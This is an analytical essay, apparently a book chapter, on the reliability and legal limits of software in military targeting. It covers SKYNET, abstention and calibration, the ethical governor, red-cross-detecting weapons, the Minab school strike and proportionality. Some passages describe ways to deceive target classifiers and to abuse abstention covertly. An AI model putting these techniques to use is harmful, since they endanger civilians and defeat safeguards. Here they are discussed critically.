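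Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent among 55 million people would produce about 99,000 false alarms. Even the lower rate would produce 4,400. Nobody knows how many couriers there were, but if there were 100 and the model found half, they would make up about 1 percent of the people flagged at the lower rate. The rates are also doubtful because they depend on finding half of only seven couriers, so one unusual courier could have changed the estimate considerably. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine in 2016 that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate.

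As evidence of success, the analysts cited the top of the ranking, where 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. They took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", but added that much remained to be done. The model was clearly finding people who interested intelligence agencies, but such people were not necessarily couriers. The visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service, according to The Intercept (2015).

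The slides show the highest-scoring person travelling between Peshawar and Lahore. They identify him as probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and label him a member of al-Qaeda, a claim he "absolutely" denied. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and reporting on al-Qaeda required him to meet people whom a courier might also meet. The suspicion probably did not start with SKYNET, because he already had a number in a US terrorism database.

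How the NSA used the results is disputed. Critics link SKYNET to drone strikes. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. The NSA declined to explain how it used the information. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the algorithm more likely advised human analysts, "or at least I would hope so".

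Zaidan later sued, believing that he was on the US "Kill List", the informal name for people whom the government considers lawful targets for killing or capture. Additions to the list went through an interagency process set out in 2013 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion*). In 2018 a federal judge dismissed Zaidan's claim because he had alleged nothing that connected SKYNET's results with the list or with a strike on anyone identified in them. A fellow journalist's claim, based on five aerial attacks that he had survived in Syria, went further, but an appeals court dismissed it in 2021 for lack of standing (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*), and neither ruling settled how the NSA used SKYNET.

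The public evidence does not support the claim that SKYNET killed thousands of innocent people. There would have been 99,000 false alarms if the NSA had acted on everyone above a threshold, but the slides show analysts examining a short list. Taking the top 500 still sets a threshold, though, and it probably reflects how many cases analysts have time for more than any judgment about the harm mistakes would cause. Such a cut-off could be sensible for choosing whom to investigate but would be indefensible for choosing whom to attack.

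### Declining to decide

Instead of acting or clearing the person, a system can abstain, which means it makes no decision and passes the case to someone else. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises ordinary cost-sensitive methods for forcing a decision in every case, even when uncertainty makes an automatic decision risky.

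A system that can refer cases instead of deciding them needs two thresholds rather than one. If r is the loss from the time and delay of a referral, referring minimizes expected loss when r is less than both the expected loss from acting, (1 − p)C1, and the expected loss from clearing the person, pC2. This holds when p is between r/C2 and 1 − r/C1. With C1 at 99, C2 at 1 and r at 0.5, the system clears people below 0.5, acts above about 0.995 and refers everyone in between. Without referral, it would also act on cases between 0.99 and 0.995.

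The benefit of abstaining depends on what happens to the referred cases. A visa system can pass them to an officer. An autonomous weapon out of radio contact cannot refer them to anyone, so its designers must ensure that abstaining means holding fire. In aid work the safe default may be to give the aid, because a family may go hungry while its case waits for review.

An operator can also abuse abstention. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that an operator can lower a model's confidence for chosen groups, so that it abstains on them and covertly denies them service. A border agency could use this to send applicants of one nationality into a slow manual queue. Overall performance would stay high, so the usual tests would miss the abuse, just as they can miss unequal error rates between groups. The paper proposes a procedure that lets outsiders verify that an abstention reflects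 genuine uncertainty.

### Confidence under changed conditions

Abstention protects people only if the system's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Confidence often does not fall enough when conditions differ from those in training. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration deteriorated even where accuracy was partly maintained. This is dangerous for a user who checks only accuracy, because the system still seems to work although its scores near the threshold no longer reliably indicate how likely it is to be right.

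In one of the broadest tests, Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image classification tasks and measured their calibration under realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner or animals photographed in a new region. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several models also helped. For single models, including a few unrelated images when correcting the confidence scores helped most. But improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under normal ones, so developers may have to decide which conditions matter more. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections made after training worked well under mild changes, but under severe ones they could leave a model worse calibrated than it was without them.

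These studies did not use military data, but the same difficulties arise in surveillance. In *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), models that classify land in satellite images tended to be overconfident in cloudy areas, where they had the least information. A new model that combines optical and radar images stayed close to calibrated, so developers can at least partly solve the problem when they know what will change.

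Types of object missing from the training data are harder to prepare for. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested classifiers on unfamiliar things that resemble familiar ones. In the aircraft test, the standard confidence score accepted 388 unfamiliar examples as known types with high confidence. A method that also checks whether other evidence supports the match rejected 375 of them. It did less well with birds, rejecting 189 of 281. An air defence system trained on a fixed list of aircraft could likewise mistake an airliner that is not on the list for a type that is. Raising the confidence threshold would not help much if the wrong answer scores 0.99.

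### Deliberate deception

An enemy can look for the conditions in which a classifier fails. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that finds targets in radar images, lists electronic jamming and deliberately misleading inputs among the things such software must withstand. The usual defence against misleading inputs is adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly alters the training images in small ways chosen to cause mistakes, and the model learns to answer correctly anyway.

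*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared leading forms of adversarial training on clean, attacked and naturally degraded images, letting each model abstain when its uncertainty was too high. Several methods made the models more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their own answers by uncertainty. The remaining errors were more likely to have low uncertainty and so escape abstention. A buyer who saw only the accuracy under attack would choose such a model and might get a less safe system.

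Their own method trains the model to estimate how much evidence it has for each answer. The simulated attacker tries to distort those estimates, and training penalises any change it causes. In their experiments this gave a better combination of accuracy and usable uncertainty than earlier methods. That is encouraging, but the attacks made only small changes to digital images, and an enemy could make much larger changes with camouflage nets, decoys or a stolen ambulance. A confidence score is therefore good evidence only in conditions like those of the tests, and commanders need another way to tell when conditions are different.

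### Whether one reliability figure can settle the matter

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an essay in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, argues that no weapon is simply reliable or unreliable. It is replying to critics who often say that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to distinguish fighters from civilians. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. Reliability should therefore be judged for a particular task and a particular user. The essay also discusses missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in their path and cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a commander fires one where both are present, it may predictably hit the wrong one, and the essay attributes this to the commander's negligence. It concludes that reliability tests should guide particular uses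 and are unlikely to justify verdicts on whole classes of weapon.

The first part of this argument is supported by the fact that the share of flagged people who are real targets depends on how common targets are. Software with fixed error rates can be right about 9 percent of the people it flags in one population and 91 percent in another, so its error rates alone cannot show whether a commander may use it. The kind of error that matters also changes with the situation. The essay suggests that autonomous drones might lawfully clear an enemy trench within a short, defined period, since armies already shell trenches without making further judgements as the shells fall. Civilians are unlikely to be in the trench, but wounded and surrendering fighters are likely to be, and a test of whether the drones can tell soldiers from civilians does not show how they would treat those fighters.

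The comparison with rifles is weaker. A soldier can see the sand and will notice when the rifle jams, but the user of an autonomous weapon may be far away, and the weapon's confidence can remain high while it makes mistakes. A jammed rifle also fails to fire, whereas a misidentification can kill someone. According to the essay, a sandstorm can make a reliable system unreliable within an hour, so a commander who judged the conditions correctly at launch may be wrong by the time the weapon selects a target.

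General conclusions are still possible even though performance depends on context. If a weapon performed badly in every realistic setting with civilians nearby, the individual assessments would justify a ban on using it near civilians. A single figure can also be enough to reject a system, since one that cannot recognise surrender in clear daylight, with cooperative actors, has no prospect of doing so in smoke. Approving a system takes more than a single figure. A commander would need error rates for each kind of protected person under the expected conditions, an estimate of how many such people are present, and a reason to think that neither the error rates nor the number of people will change before the weapon stops searching.

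## Fixed prohibitions built into software

A threshold makes an attack depend on how confident a system is. Developers can also prohibit some attacks, such as those on hospitals, at any level of confidence by writing code that checks each proposed action before it reaches the weapon. Such a rule is easy for a computer to apply, but it can block an attack on a hospital only if a sensor, a database or a person has identified the building as a hospital.

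### The ethical governor

The best-known design of this kind is the ethical governor, which the roboticists Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009 with US Army funding. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses an armed robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and every lethal action has to pass through it.

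The governor stores each rule as a record. One field marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation, another switches it on or off, and a third expresses it as a logical formula. Other fields hold the rule's legal source and a human-readable description. Rules from the law of war go into a long-term store, and the designers wanted any change to it to require two separate authorisations. Rules of engagement, the orders that define when troops may use force on a particular mission, go into a short-term store.

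Suppose the robot is a drone whose control software proposes to bomb a group of soldiers. The governor first turns sensor readings and mission files into short statements. One is "target is within the kill zone", the area where the mission permits attacks. Another is "target is discriminated", which means the drone has identified the target with enough certainty to pass a threshold that people set before the mission. The governor works out these statements again for every proposed action.

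It then evaluates the active prohibitions. All of them must come out false, because a true one means that the attack would break the rule. If they are all false, the governor evaluates the obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and at least one must be true. With prohibitions F₁ to Fₘ and obligations O₁ to Oₙ, it allows force only if

(not F₁ and … and not Fₘ) and (O₁ or … or Oₙ).

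If this condition fails, the governor blocks the attack, and in the prototype the drone continues its flight. The governor also reports which rule caused the block, so the planning software can look for an alternative and the operator can learn the reason. If the condition holds, a further step looks for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians, and can still withhold force.

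The drone holds fire by default, because the governor permits an attack only if an obligation is active and no prohibition applies. A drone with no active obligations cannot use lethal force, however many enemies it identifies. The rules are fairly easy for a lawyer to review, because adding a prohibition can only reduce the attacks that the governor permits and adding an obligation can only increase them.

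Missing information is more troublesome. If the drone cannot identify a target, "target is discriminated" is false and the governor holds fire. But if the drone overlooks a hospital, the statement that would trigger the hospital prohibition is also false, so the attack can go ahead. Because the formula's statements can only be true or false, it cannot distinguish an overlooked hospital from the absence of one.

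The team tested the governor in a simulator, with a drone programmed to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The governor detected that they were near a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition applied and one obligation did, so the governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

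These scenarios showed that the program applied its rules as written, but not that a real drone could recognise a funeral or find the edge of a cemetery. The figures for the weapons' effects were hypothetical. The designers acknowledged assuming that robots could identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty in the confusion of war, which they believed would eventually be possible. Without these abilities, the governor's logic offers little protection. If a model misclassifies an airliner as a fighter with a score of 0.99, "target is discriminated" will be true, and a prohibition on attacking airliners will not apply.

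### How a law changes when it becomes a formula

The rule that protected the mourners has a description, which forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science. The wording resembles that of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which require attackers to spare such buildings as far as possible, provided that nobody is using them for military purposes at the time. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property also makes an exception where military necessity imperatively requires it. The governor does not evaluate the description, however. It evaluates this formula:

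target discriminated AND target within proximity of a cultural landmark.

The formula protects more than the law does, because it covers anyone near a protected building as well as the building itself. Soldiers camped in a field beside an empty chapel are lawful targets, as long as the attackers take proper care over the chapel. The governor would block an attack on them even with a weapon that could not damage the chapel. The treaties give no distance for what counts as near, so somebody has to choose one. A radius of 50 metres covers about 0.8 hectares, and a radius of 500 metres covers about 79. In an old city, 500-metre circles might leave almost nowhere to fight. The rule's description does not mention cemeteries, so counting one as a landmark was also a choice.

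The formula leaves out the exceptions. If a sniper fires from a church tower, the law may permit a proportionate attack on him, but the governor will block it while the rule is active. An operator could switch the rule off, but that would remove the protection from every other church on the mission. An enemy who learned of the rule could park tanks beside monuments, which would endanger the monuments if other weapons in the area had no governor.

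The hospital rule evidently works differently. The convoy was close to the hospital, yet no prohibition stopped the attack, and the governor rejected only release points from which the blast would have damaged the hospital. The hospital therefore had no buffer zone like the cemetery's, although the law protects hospitals at least as strongly. Someone who read only the rules' descriptions would not notice this difference, because each description forbids attacks on a kind of building.

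A developer could bring the landmark formula closer to the law by adding "and the landmark is not in military use". The drone would then have to establish whether anyone was using a church for military purposes. If it wrongly concluded that someone was, the church would lose the protection that the original formula gives it. The original formula is more dependable because it omits a fact that is hard to observe, but it also blocks some lawful attacks.

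### A weapon that can only cancel a strike

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that reasoning about everything the law permits, including proportionality, requires complex machine logic that could introduce fatal errors of its own. They instead propose a "minimally-just" weapon that does much less. People choose the target through normal military procedures, and the weapon aborts the strike if its sensors unexpectedly detect something protected in the target area, such as a red cross, a protected site, a surrender beacon or, if the technology allows, fighters too badly hurt to fight. For example, a missile could turn away from a Red Cross building, or a guided bomb could turn away from a bridge that a passenger train was crossing.

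In their view, armed forces have a moral duty to build such weapons, but building something like the full ethical governor is optional and might even be wrong. In *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the paper, Scholz and Galliott claimed that the weapon "will never" take action to harm protected people or infrastructure. This is too strong, because a missile that fails to detect a hospital's red cross will hit the hospital if someone has ordered it to. The design guarantees only that the check will not start an attack that nobody ordered.

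If people order the same strikes as they would without the check, and cancelling a strike hurts nobody, the check cannot increase the harm to protected people, because it only cancels strikes and never adds any. Galliott and Scholz consider several ways of defeating the check and conclude that these do not weaken the moral case for it.

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, an unlawful deception that lawyers call perfidy. Galliott and Scholz reply that armies could ask the Red Cross about suspicious emblems and that surveillance would pick up new ones. They add that the weapon reacts only to unexpected emblems, so it ignores any that planners have already seen and judged to be false. This deals with a truck painted last week, but not with a crew that unrolls a painted sheet while the missile is in the air.

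An attacker deceived by a fake emblem might then lose only a missile, which has to come down somewhere safe. But some cancelled strikes would have protected people. For example, a weapon guarding a crowded checkpoint would not fire at an approaching ambulance full of explosives.

Having the weapon ignore emblems that planners expect also weakens the protection of real hospitals. If planners wrongly conclude that a hospital is a disguised command post, they will expect its red cross, and the weapon will strike anyway. The more often an enemy used fake emblems, the more readily planners would reach that conclusion.

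An enemy could also alter how an object looks to the software. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which markings that resembled wear and tear caused a classifier to label every altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed sign. The researchers had cropped the signs by hand, which a missile could not do. Galliott and Scholz give more weight to a second team's repeat of the test, in which the software first had to find the sign in the scene and made no errors. They find it hard to imagine markings that would work at every angle, distance and light level, but they call for more research.

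A disagreement about road signs is weak evidence for how missiles would perform against an enemy trying to deceive them. Galliott and Scholz also want developers to publish the code and data. Researchers could then find weaknesses and poorer countries could adopt the system cheaply, but enemies could also practise deceiving it. If they used markings to stop the software from recognising a real red cross, the hospital would be no worse off than without the check. Markings that only the software would classify as a red cross would be more useful to them, because they could protect a military target without planners noticing anything to investigate.

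These tricks don't make people order more strikes on protected sites, but relying on the check might. Galliott and Scholz warn that operators of more complex systems could come to depend on those systems and lose their skill at making moral decisions. They do not apply this warning to their own proposal, but planners who know that the missile will check for a red cross have less reason to check for one themselves.

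Suppose two of every 1,000 targets that planners approve are protected sites approved by mistake, and the weapon catches 60 percent of such mistakes. It then hits 0.8 protected sites per 1,000 approved targets. If the planners become less careful and their mistakes rise to six per 1,000, the weapon hits 2.4, which is more than the two it would have hit with no check and the original error rate. In general, a weapon that catches a share c of the mistakes reduces the number of protected sites hit only if mistakes increase by a factor of less than 1/(1 − c), which is 2.5 in this example.

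Commanders would find it hard to tell which side of that line they were on. Galliott and Scholz would have the weapon log its response for later review, but a log of cancelled strikes does not show how many emblems the sensors missed. These weapons would probably spare some protected sites if an army kept all its other checks as they were. The weapons do not enforce that condition, so the army would have to.

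### Mission orders that a program can check

Limits on place, time and permission are better suited to software than most rules of war. A navigation system can usually determine where a vehicle is, a clock can measure how long it has been there, and a program can check whether a commander's approval has arrived. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to write such limits into a robot's orders so that both officers and programs can check them. Most of the work comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, which trains military officers.

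The robot's software is modelled on a ship's chain of command. The lowest level carries out orders such as turning the rudder 30 degrees, the middle level runs tasks such as searching an area, and the top level corresponds to the captain. The top level handles most ethical rules and represents the mission as a chart of goals joined by arrows.

Up to three arrows can leave each goal. The robot follows one if it succeeds, another if it fails irrecoverably, and the third if it recognises that continuing would break a rule. A broken engine and a forbidden attack usually call for different responses, so the designers did not want to treat both as failures.

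A navy might send an armed, unmanned boat to find a hostile vessel, with orders to stay inside a mapped rectangle, end the search after six hours and get a commander's approval before firing. If the commander refuses or does not answer in time, the boat switches to a goal such as "withdraw and report".

Before launch, a program translates the chart into a formal language and runs queries on it. These can prove that the vehicles are able to complete their goals and that no vehicle will break a rule in any possible course of the mission. They can also show that at least one course might achieve the mission's goals, which is a separate check because vehicles that did nothing would also break no rules. Repeated steps make proofs harder, so the designers allow them only with a time limit that ensures the mission will end. The governor examines one action at a time during the mission, whereas these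 checks cover the whole mission in advance and could reveal a missing approval step in time to add it.

Brutzman and colleagues contrast their method with systems that learn to maximise a numerical reward, which may put the reward for completing the mission above ethical behaviour. Their guarantee, however, covers only the chart. For each vehicle, a planner enters which rules the vehicle can recognise it is about to break. If the planner wrongly enters that a boat can recognise a hospital ship, the proof will still succeed. The designers explicitly assume that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough, and they leave the signs of an imminent breach to separate documents. They also assume that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities.

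These assumptions are modest for a rectangle and a six-hour limit, although an enemy can jam or mislead satellite navigation. But for a rule against attacking people who are surrendering, the proof assumes that surrender is recognised correctly, which is the hard part.

The formal language treats a missing fact as unknown, while the governor's formulas in effect treat it as false. Treating missing facts as unknown has side effects, although it sounds safer. A restriction intended as a limit can lead the program to infer that something nobody mentioned exists. The program may also infer that two names refer to the same thing. The team was exploring a replacement.

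Brutzman and colleagues claim "tested operational maturity" for their framework and mention sea trials with two underwater robots, Phoenix and Aries. They report no results from those trials, so their paper gives no evidence of how often a vehicle at sea detects that it is about to break a rule.

### Lists of protected sites

Software can also block attacks on certain locations. Armed forces keep no-strike lists of places such as hospitals, schools and religious buildings, and a program can compare thousands of proposed targets with such a list in moments. Galliott and Scholz suggest loading these locations into the weapon itself.

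Keeping the list accurate takes much more work. People have to add new schools, remove clinics that have closed, correct wrong coordinates and copy every change to each system that uses the list. Databases of enemy facilities need the same care, because a facility that was listed correctly can later become civilian. If 3 percent of the entries in a database go out of date each year and nobody corrects them, about a quarter will be wrong after nine years.

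### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of a US air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

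The fullest account of the causes comes from unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US records still classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images suggest that the walls and entrances separating the school from the base were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed and recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database that military planners use for targeting.

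The outdated record then went into Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000. Staff spent minutes on target list work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The officials told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

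If the officials are right, the staff were relying on a check that did not exist, which is worse than relying too heavily on one that works some of the time. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such a review was usual but not required, and the officials could not tell whether it would have exposed the mistake.

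In a separate inquiry, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe US forces carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. It concluded that the United States had failed to update its intelligence or confirm that the building was a military objective, and had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the target was civilian. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

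The two inquiries agree that the intelligence was out of date and that nobody verified it adequately. They seem to differ on what made the school a target. The UN mission reported that US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, while the Pentagon officials emphasised the site's old classification. Both accounts could be true. A better list of protected sites would correct an outdated classification but not a false report about a commander, which would need a different check.

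The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The same article cites a *Washington Post* report that planners used Maven to generate and prioritise targets during the campaign. This makes it plausible, but does not show, that software ranked the school.

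It is also unclear whether any model examined recent images of the site, or what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens. The same wrong record could have misled planners who used paper maps. AI may have contributed mainly by shortening the planning, which removed time when somebody might have looked at a photograph of the site.

Most press accounts of the Pentagon investigation rely on the same Bloomberg interviews, so they do not confirm one another. The investigators' report could answer some of these questions. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold it at least until after the November midterms, and draft bills in both houses of Congress sought to force its release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской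 Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional news item that draws on *The Atlantic*, reported that the causes of the strike were still not public.

A software rule against attacking schools would not necessarily have saved this one. An ethical governor might well have checked whether the target was a school by using the database that described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The prohibition would then not have been triggered, and the governor could have allowed the strike without any fault in its logic. The weapon that Galliott and Scholz propose would have had to recognise a school that had no red cross, perhaps from its football pitch. A no-strike list could have blocked the attack if somebody had added the school to it from a source other than the targeting database.

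After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies and facts that would rule the target out. According to Zee News, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Commanders cannot tell how far to trust the function without knowing how many anomalies it missed, and staff now have more reason to expect the software to find their mistakes.

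A simpler rule would be to date every classification and block any strike on a site whose record nobody had confirmed in, say, the past six months. The program would only need to compare two dates, not recognise a school. But at half an hour per site, confirming the records for 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about three working days for 20 analysts. A commander in a hurry could have the analysts renew the dates in bulk without looking at the images, and the program would accept them.

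## Weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage

A program can block a strike on a listed school without knowing the strike's purpose, but it cannot apply the proportionality rule in the same way, because that rule sets no fixed limit on civilian harm.

Gillard (2018), in a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, divides the assessment into steps. Attackers first work out what incidental harm the attack would cause and whether they could reasonably foresee it. They then assign weights to that harm and to the military advantage they anticipate, and compare the two. Later events can show whether the prediction of harm was good, but they cannot confirm the weighing, which is a judgement about what matters and how much.

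### Why proportionality is harder to specify than distinction

Distinguishing combatants from civilians usually depends on facts, such as whether a man belonged to an armed group. Lawyers dispute some cases, but better information would settle most of them. Proportionality also requires a value judgment. If destroying a bridge would kill nine civilians, no further information about the bridge or those people would settle whether nine deaths are too many for the military advantage gained.

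The proportionality rule is hard to apply partly because it compares unlike things. Noll (2013) argues in *Analogy at War* that relating civilian losses to military advantage requires a third element to which both can be related. A shopper can compare shoes and a train ticket by price, but the law of war has no such common measure.

The military advantage also depends on the wider plan. If an enemy can cross a river by either of two bridges, destroying one may achieve almost nothing, while destroying both stops the advance. Software that scores targets one at a time would undervalue each bridge or count the whole benefit twice. Britain and several other states have declared that they take the advantage to be that of the attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. To estimate that advantage, a program would need to know what the commander plans to do next and how likely the plan is to work.

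Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, point out that investigators must not use what they learned later. Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, writes that the actual outcome has only limited relevance because the proportionality rule applies before and during an attack. Wright, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, proposes a partly subjective and partly objective standard for "excessive", under which a commander's honest opinion would matter but not be decisive.

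Developers can use death counts to train a model to predict casualties, but not to label which attacks were excessive, because that depends on the harm expected beforehand. A strike that killed 20 people may have been lawful if nobody could have known they were sheltering in the cellar, and one that killed nobody may have been unlawful if the commander expected 50 deaths.

### Estimating the harm

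Armed forces use the term "collateral damage" for incidental harm to civilians and their property. The ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* calls the term a euphemism. Armed forces had methods for estimating this harm long before they used machine learning. The American method, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), has five levels, from a rough first look to an estimate of casualties.

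In outline, analysts look up the radius within which each weapon could harm people or damage buildings. If a house lies inside the radius, they look for ways to spare it, such as moving the aim point or setting the fuse so that the bomb explodes underground. If the house is still at risk, they estimate how many people would be killed or hurt, starting from the typical number of occupants for that kind of building and adjusting for any recent observations of the site.

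A simplified estimate of expected civilian harm multiplies the number of civilians present by the share whom the weapon would kill or injure. If that share is a quarter, the estimate for a building is ten casualties at night, when 40 civilians sleep there, and two at noon, when only eight are there. An error in the number of civilians present can change the estimate more than an error in the weapon's expected effects.

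The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It also leaves out passers-by and cars whose presence analysts cannot predict with reasonable certainty, so it can estimate zero casualties beside a busy road even when someone is likely to die. Harm other than blast casualties is also relevant under the law. Gillard includes disease and damage to the natural environment, and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, although it is hard to measure.

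Machine learning could improve some parts of civilian casualty estimates, for instance by estimating from recent images how many people use a building. Testers could check whether the casualty estimates are calibrated, since strikes with an estimate of five should cause five casualties on average. This would require someone to count the casualties afterwards, which is difficult if the attacker does not control the ground.

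A single expected figure also hides how the risk is distributed. A strike certain to kill four people and one with a one-in-ten chance of killing 40 both have an expected toll of four. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe a tendency to treat the certainty the law requires as a threshold, including for whether a possible harm enters the proportionality calculation at all. A commander who ignored any harm with a probability below 20 percent would count four deaths for the first strike and none for the second. The treaty refers to harm that "may be expected" and does not specify whether to apply a threshold or weight harm by its probability, so a developer would have to choose.

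### What a casualty cut-off decides

Before an operation, some armed forces set a casualty cut-off value for the number of expected civilian casualties. Under the 2015 US instruction, a target whose estimate exceeds the cut-off becomes "sensitive" and must go through a separate approval process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the method neither adds to nor reduces anyone's duties under the law of war.

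The cut-off reflects how much expected civilian harm a government will let a commander decide on without asking. It does not account for what the strike would gain, and it can be low for political reasons, such as an ally's objections. With a cut-off of five, a commander needs no special approval to destroy an empty truck in a strike expected to kill three civilians, even though that harm may well be excessive. Special approval is required if silencing a missile battery that is firing on a city is expected to kill eight civilians, although that strike may be lawful.

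If a developer programs the cut-off for expected civilian harm as a constraint, H ≤ h, a rule about who must approve a strike becomes a rule about which strikes are allowed, and every strike under the limit appears to have been judged acceptable already. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its estimation method as a tool to support decisions, not a restrictive framework. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed numerical cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, after they became common in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. An army without a numerical cut-off still has to decide which strikes a junior commander may approve alone.

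### The missing weight

A small example shows where the estimate ends and the judgement begins. Option A has a military advantage of 10 and would be expected to kill four civilians. Option B has an advantage of 6 and would be expected to kill one. A planning tool gives each option the score

advantage − w × deaths,

where w is the penalty for each civilian death. Option A scores 10 − 4w and option B scores 6 − w. They are equal when w is 4/3. Below that value the tool recommends A, and above it B. At w = 1, A wins by six to five. At w = 2, B wins by four to two.

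The law does not specify a value for w. The crossover value of 4/3 has no meaning by itself because it depends on how the military advantages are rated. A staff officer who rated the same two advantages at 20 and 12 would move it to 8/3. Forecast errors also move the crossover. If A would kill two people instead of the forecast four, A would score higher for every w below 4.

Knowing which option is better doesn't determine whether either is lawful. If "excessive" meant only that the weighted deaths outweigh the advantage, A would be unlawful for w above 2.5 and B for w above 6. At a w of 2, A is the worse choice but isn't excessive. Many lawyers would say that "excessive" requires a larger imbalance, which adds a second number that no treaty provides.

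Software can rule out some options without either number. An option C with an advantage of 5 and three expected deaths is worse than B on both counts, so a program can discard it whatever w is. Somebody would still have to choose between A and B.

### How the ethical governor weighs harm

The ethical governor weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage after a proposed attack has passed its prohibitions and obligations. It starts with the most effective weapon and finds the release points from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any that would break a prohibition and selects the one with the lowest expected harm from the rest. Then it checks whether that harm is acceptable given the target's military necessity, a rating from 1 to 5 that people must supply. If the harm is too great, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it holds fire.

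The check uses a table instead of w. The governor permits attacks on targets rated 1 only if no collateral damage is expected. It permits low damage for targets rated 2, medium damage for those rated 3 or 4, and even high damage for those rated 5, so whoever rates a target 5 in effect disables the proportionality test. The designers described these values as purely hypothetical.

The convoy in the simulation had a rating of 2, so the governor could accept a release point that endangered the taxi. With a rating of 1, it would have rejected that release point. The program calculated the geometry, but whether it could endanger the taxi depended on a rating that a person had entered.

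The published procedure also differs from the duty to take precautions. The program stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result, so it may never consider a smaller one that would have spared every civilian. A lawyer would want to know whether the smaller weapon could have achieved the military objective.

### How far experts agree

If trained people shared roughly the same w, developers could learn it from them even though no treaty states it. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment that tested whether they do. The peer-reviewed account is *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020).

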